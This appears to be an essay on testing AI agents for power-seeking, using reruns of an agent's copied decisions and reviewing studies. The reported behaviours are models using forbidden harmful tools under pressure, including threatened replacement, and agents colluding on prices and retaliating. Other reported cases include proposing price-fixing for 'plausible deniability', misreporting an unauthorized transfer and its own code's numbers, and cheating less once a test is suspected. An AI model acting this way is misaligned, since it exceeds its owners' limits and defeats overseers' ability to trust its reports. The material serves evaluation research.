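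In each scenario, a model had a safe tool and a harmful one that its instructions forbade. Both supposedly did the job, but the safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things like deadlines, money or the model's possible replacement. On average, the 12 models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the last message. OpenAI's o3 reached 10.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%.

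The models also started using the harmful tool at different points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful tool use was close to its maximum by the fourth message, while GPT-4o's rose more steadily. But a model that first uses the harmful tool at the tenth message has also seen the safe tool fail many times and had more chances to use the harmful one. Because only the harmful tool could finish the task, using it shows that a model was strongly driven to finish, but not that it sought more control than the task required.

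Sehwag and colleagues also found that when they gave the harmful tools innocuous names and left the warnings about them unchanged, OpenAI's o4-mini used them in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%. Similarly, one copy of the ice cream agent might refuse to pay an "exclusion fee" while another pays the same amount for a "priority partnership". An evaluator who tries only one name could mistake the agent's reaction to the wording for a judgment about control.

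The three reruns are more informative together, because agents with different aims should respond differently.

| What the agent wants | Rival can't be hurt | Mandate of three periods | Fee above the owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit for the owner | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A weaker rival, even at a loss | Refuses | Signs | Pays up to a limit |
| A hold over the dairy | Signs | Signs | Pays up to a limit |
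| Profit for the owner, but it is careless | Sometimes signs | Sometimes signs | Sometimes pays |

Real agents may have mixed aims, and a careless agent could produce any of these patterns by luck if the evaluator uses only a few copies. The test also can't distinguish an agent that breaks the owner's rules to earn more profit from an obedient one, because neither gives up profit for control.

### Copying the whole market

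In a simulation, an evaluator can copy the agent's competitors and customers along with the agent. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) did this to find out why some AI agents keep prices high. Two sellers might both charge a lot because each would punish the other for undercutting, or because neither pays attention to the other. If neither ever cuts its price, their records look the same in both cases.

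Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the evaluator makes one of them charge 1.63. If the other drops to 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. The copy and the original use the same random numbers, so almost any difference between them comes from the forced cut.

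Researchers trained some small language models against a rival that copied the model's last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when the researchers forced one model in a pair to cut its price by 10%, models trained against the copycat didn't respond, so undercutting them was profitable. Models trained against the undercutter matched the cut, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

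Like the two firms in Ordover and Willig's example, these pairs had the same accounts and different strategies. The method also needs some calibration. Tran and Yu checked that it detected agents they had told to punish, and compared the results with those of agents that cared only about the current period and so had no reason to punish. When they multiplied all prices by ten, six of seven untrained set-ups priced differently relative to the market, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the size of the numbers. An evaluator could test the dairy's fee in the same way, by multiplying every other amount by ten. An agent that pays up to $700 for control should then pay up to $7,000.

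Reruns show the effect of a change more clearly when unchanged copies behave identically. Tran and Yu found that unchanged copies of models they ran themselves gave the same answer 94–98% of the time, but those they accessed through OpenAI's online service agreed only 23–45% of the time. An owner who rents a model online would need many more copies to detect the same effect.

### When most alarms are false

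Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few runs involve power-seeking. For example, if 20 of 1,000 runs involve power-seeking, a test that detects 80% of them flags 16. If the test also flags 10% of the other 980 runs, it produces 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are then correct.

The evaluator can apply a second test of the same quality to the runs that the first one flagged. If the two tests err independently, the second flags about 12.8 of the 16 power-seeking runs and 9.8 of the 98 others. About 57% of the runs flagged by both tests are then power-seeking, but the evaluator misses about seven of the original 20 power-seeking runs.

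Real tests probably won't be independent. Copies of the agent restored from the same moment share the same notes, so a mistaken note that the lease runs for three years may make the agent fail both the short-mandate rerun and the price rerun. If half of the wrongly flagged runs also fail the second test, 49 false alarms remain and only 21% of alarms are right. Improving one test can be more useful than adding another. If comparison purchases such as the freezer cut a single test's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% and it still catches as many power-seekers, 62% of its alarms are right.

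*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models by putting them in charge of a Linux computer for a total of 2,800 tasks, to see whether they acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what a task required. Another AI model read the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers judged 11 of those, about one in five, to be false alarms. After a correction for such errors, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.56%.

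Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of apparent power-seeking, and Azarm and colleagues think hallucination explains part of it. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on them without being asked, guessing what they involved. A shop agent that ordered next summer's cream in January might also seem to be seeking power when it was actually confused. Across all the models, the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16–20 steps and 1.0% on those that took five or fewer. Running a shop takes thousands of steps, so an agent would have many chances to seek power or become confused.

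Missed cases are harder to count. The reviewers checked a sample of the tasks that the judging model had cleared, found no missed cases, and assumed there were none among all 2,749. If 1% of those tasks were missed cases, there would be about 27 beyond the 40 the reviewers confirmed. The judging model did flag all 40 runs in which the researchers had instructed a model to seek power, but an agent following instructions has no reason to be subtle, so those runs may have been easier to detect.

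### What agents write about their motives

An agent's written reasoning is appealing as evidence because it can contain the motive in plain words, and some of it is clearly honest. For example, when Azarm and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, the model noted that it had reached 69%, wrote that it would fix some earlier failures, and began fixing them.

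In other cases, models write one thing and do another. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote about them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. An owner who judged those models by their notes would have wrongly concluded that they retaliated.

Innocent-sounding statements are no more reliable. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, more than 99% of the answers were "no", yet many of the models then used them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a Gemini model described its own unauthorized transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer". The record of its actions alone showed that this was false.

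A convincing explanation can make an evaluator dismiss a correct warning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading records in which Claude Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that the automatic graders appeared to have made a mistake. But the graders were right, because the model had misreported some of the numbers in its own code, which hid what its solutions did.

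An agent's damaging admissions deserve somewhat more weight than its excuses, because an agent that expects people to read its notes has less reason to invent admissions. Andon Labs reports that when Fable 5 proposed price-fixing under another name in the vending-machine games, it wrote that the name offered "plausible deniability". Together, the proposal and this remark are good evidence that the model knew it was proposing price-fixing.

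Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call a model's written reasoning "defeasible evidence", meaning that other evidence can overturn it. In 78 of the 83 shortcuts they could confirm from the records, the model's own text connected the shortcut with completing the task. This fits their finding that models rarely took useless shortcuts, and each result makes the other more believable.

An evaluator can use reruns to test an agent's written explanation. If the grocery agent wrote that it bought the honey because next year's harvest might fail, the evaluator can tell the copies that the beekeeper has guaranteed next year's supply at $9 a jar. If the copies go back to buying 400 jars, the explanation gains support. If they still buy all 1,000, fear of a bad harvest wasn't necessary for the purchase.

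### Agents that suspect a test

Reruns are much less useful if the copies realize they are being tested. peralice gave two models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make a power-seeking agent look harmless.

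Suspicion can also make an agent lose money, as it did when Fable 5.2 ran a simulated vending machine. 新智元 reports that the model recalled the research paper describing the test, including how the simulation calculated demand for each product. It treated customers' complaints as test questions and paid 40% more than necessary for goods. Andon Labs thinks excessive caution explains only part of the model's poor result.

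A model can suspect it is being tested without writing so, which means that checking for such remarks doesn't solve the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks of this kind in only 11 of their 1,680 runs. Anthropic tries to detect such suspicions inside its models. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The company says little about how this changed the model's behavior, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Nobody can correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

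Evaluators can partly measure how awareness of being tested affects the copies' choices by running every test with and without a statement that it is a test. If the copies refuse the cream contract only when they see the statement, their refusals in other tests are weak evidence of good behavior. If they sign either way, awareness probably isn't the reason, though they may have suspected a test even without the statement.

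Rerunning a real decision has an advantage over inventing a scenario, because most of what the agent sees is its own business history. But the agent may try to verify the fact that the evaluator changed. An agent told about the rival's new dairy might look up the dairy's website or email the owner. The evaluator needs a believable answer to each inquiry that doesn't push the agent toward either choice.

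### Free control and live markets

When control is free, an evaluator can sometimes test how much the agent values it by adding a cost. Suppose only the agent has the password to the shop's reserve account. The evaluator could tell copies of the agent that the bank charges $50 a month less if the owner also has access. Most copies that hadn't thought about the password should now share it. A copy that keeps it secret gives up $50 a month to remain in sole control, a sacrifice that was missing from the original records.

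A threat to cut off a competitor's supplies can also cost the agent no profit if the competitor obeys. The evaluator can use Tran and Yu's method to force the competitor to disobey in a copy of the market. If the agent then stops selling to the competitor, it is giving up profit to enforce its threat. If it keeps selling, it was probably bluffing. The evaluator may need to force disobedience more than once, because some agents might punish only a competitor that keeps disobeying.

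All of this is harder with a real business because the owner can't copy the dairy, the rival or the town's customers. A rerun can show what the agent would decide on Monday. But if the negotiations last a month, somebody has to simulate the dairy's replies, and a simulated dairy may give in sooner than a real one. Tran and Yu suggest auditing such agents in an artificial replica of their market or comparing similar real markets, but they expect both methods to give less precise results.

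An owner with many shops could turn that comparison into an experiment, for example by giving randomly chosen agents a shorter mandate and checking whether they sign fewer exclusive contracts. To avoid harming real suppliers and rivals, the owner can require approval for every such contract and count how many the agents try to sign. The agents would probably notice that the owner rejects most of their requests, so the first few from each agent are the most informative.
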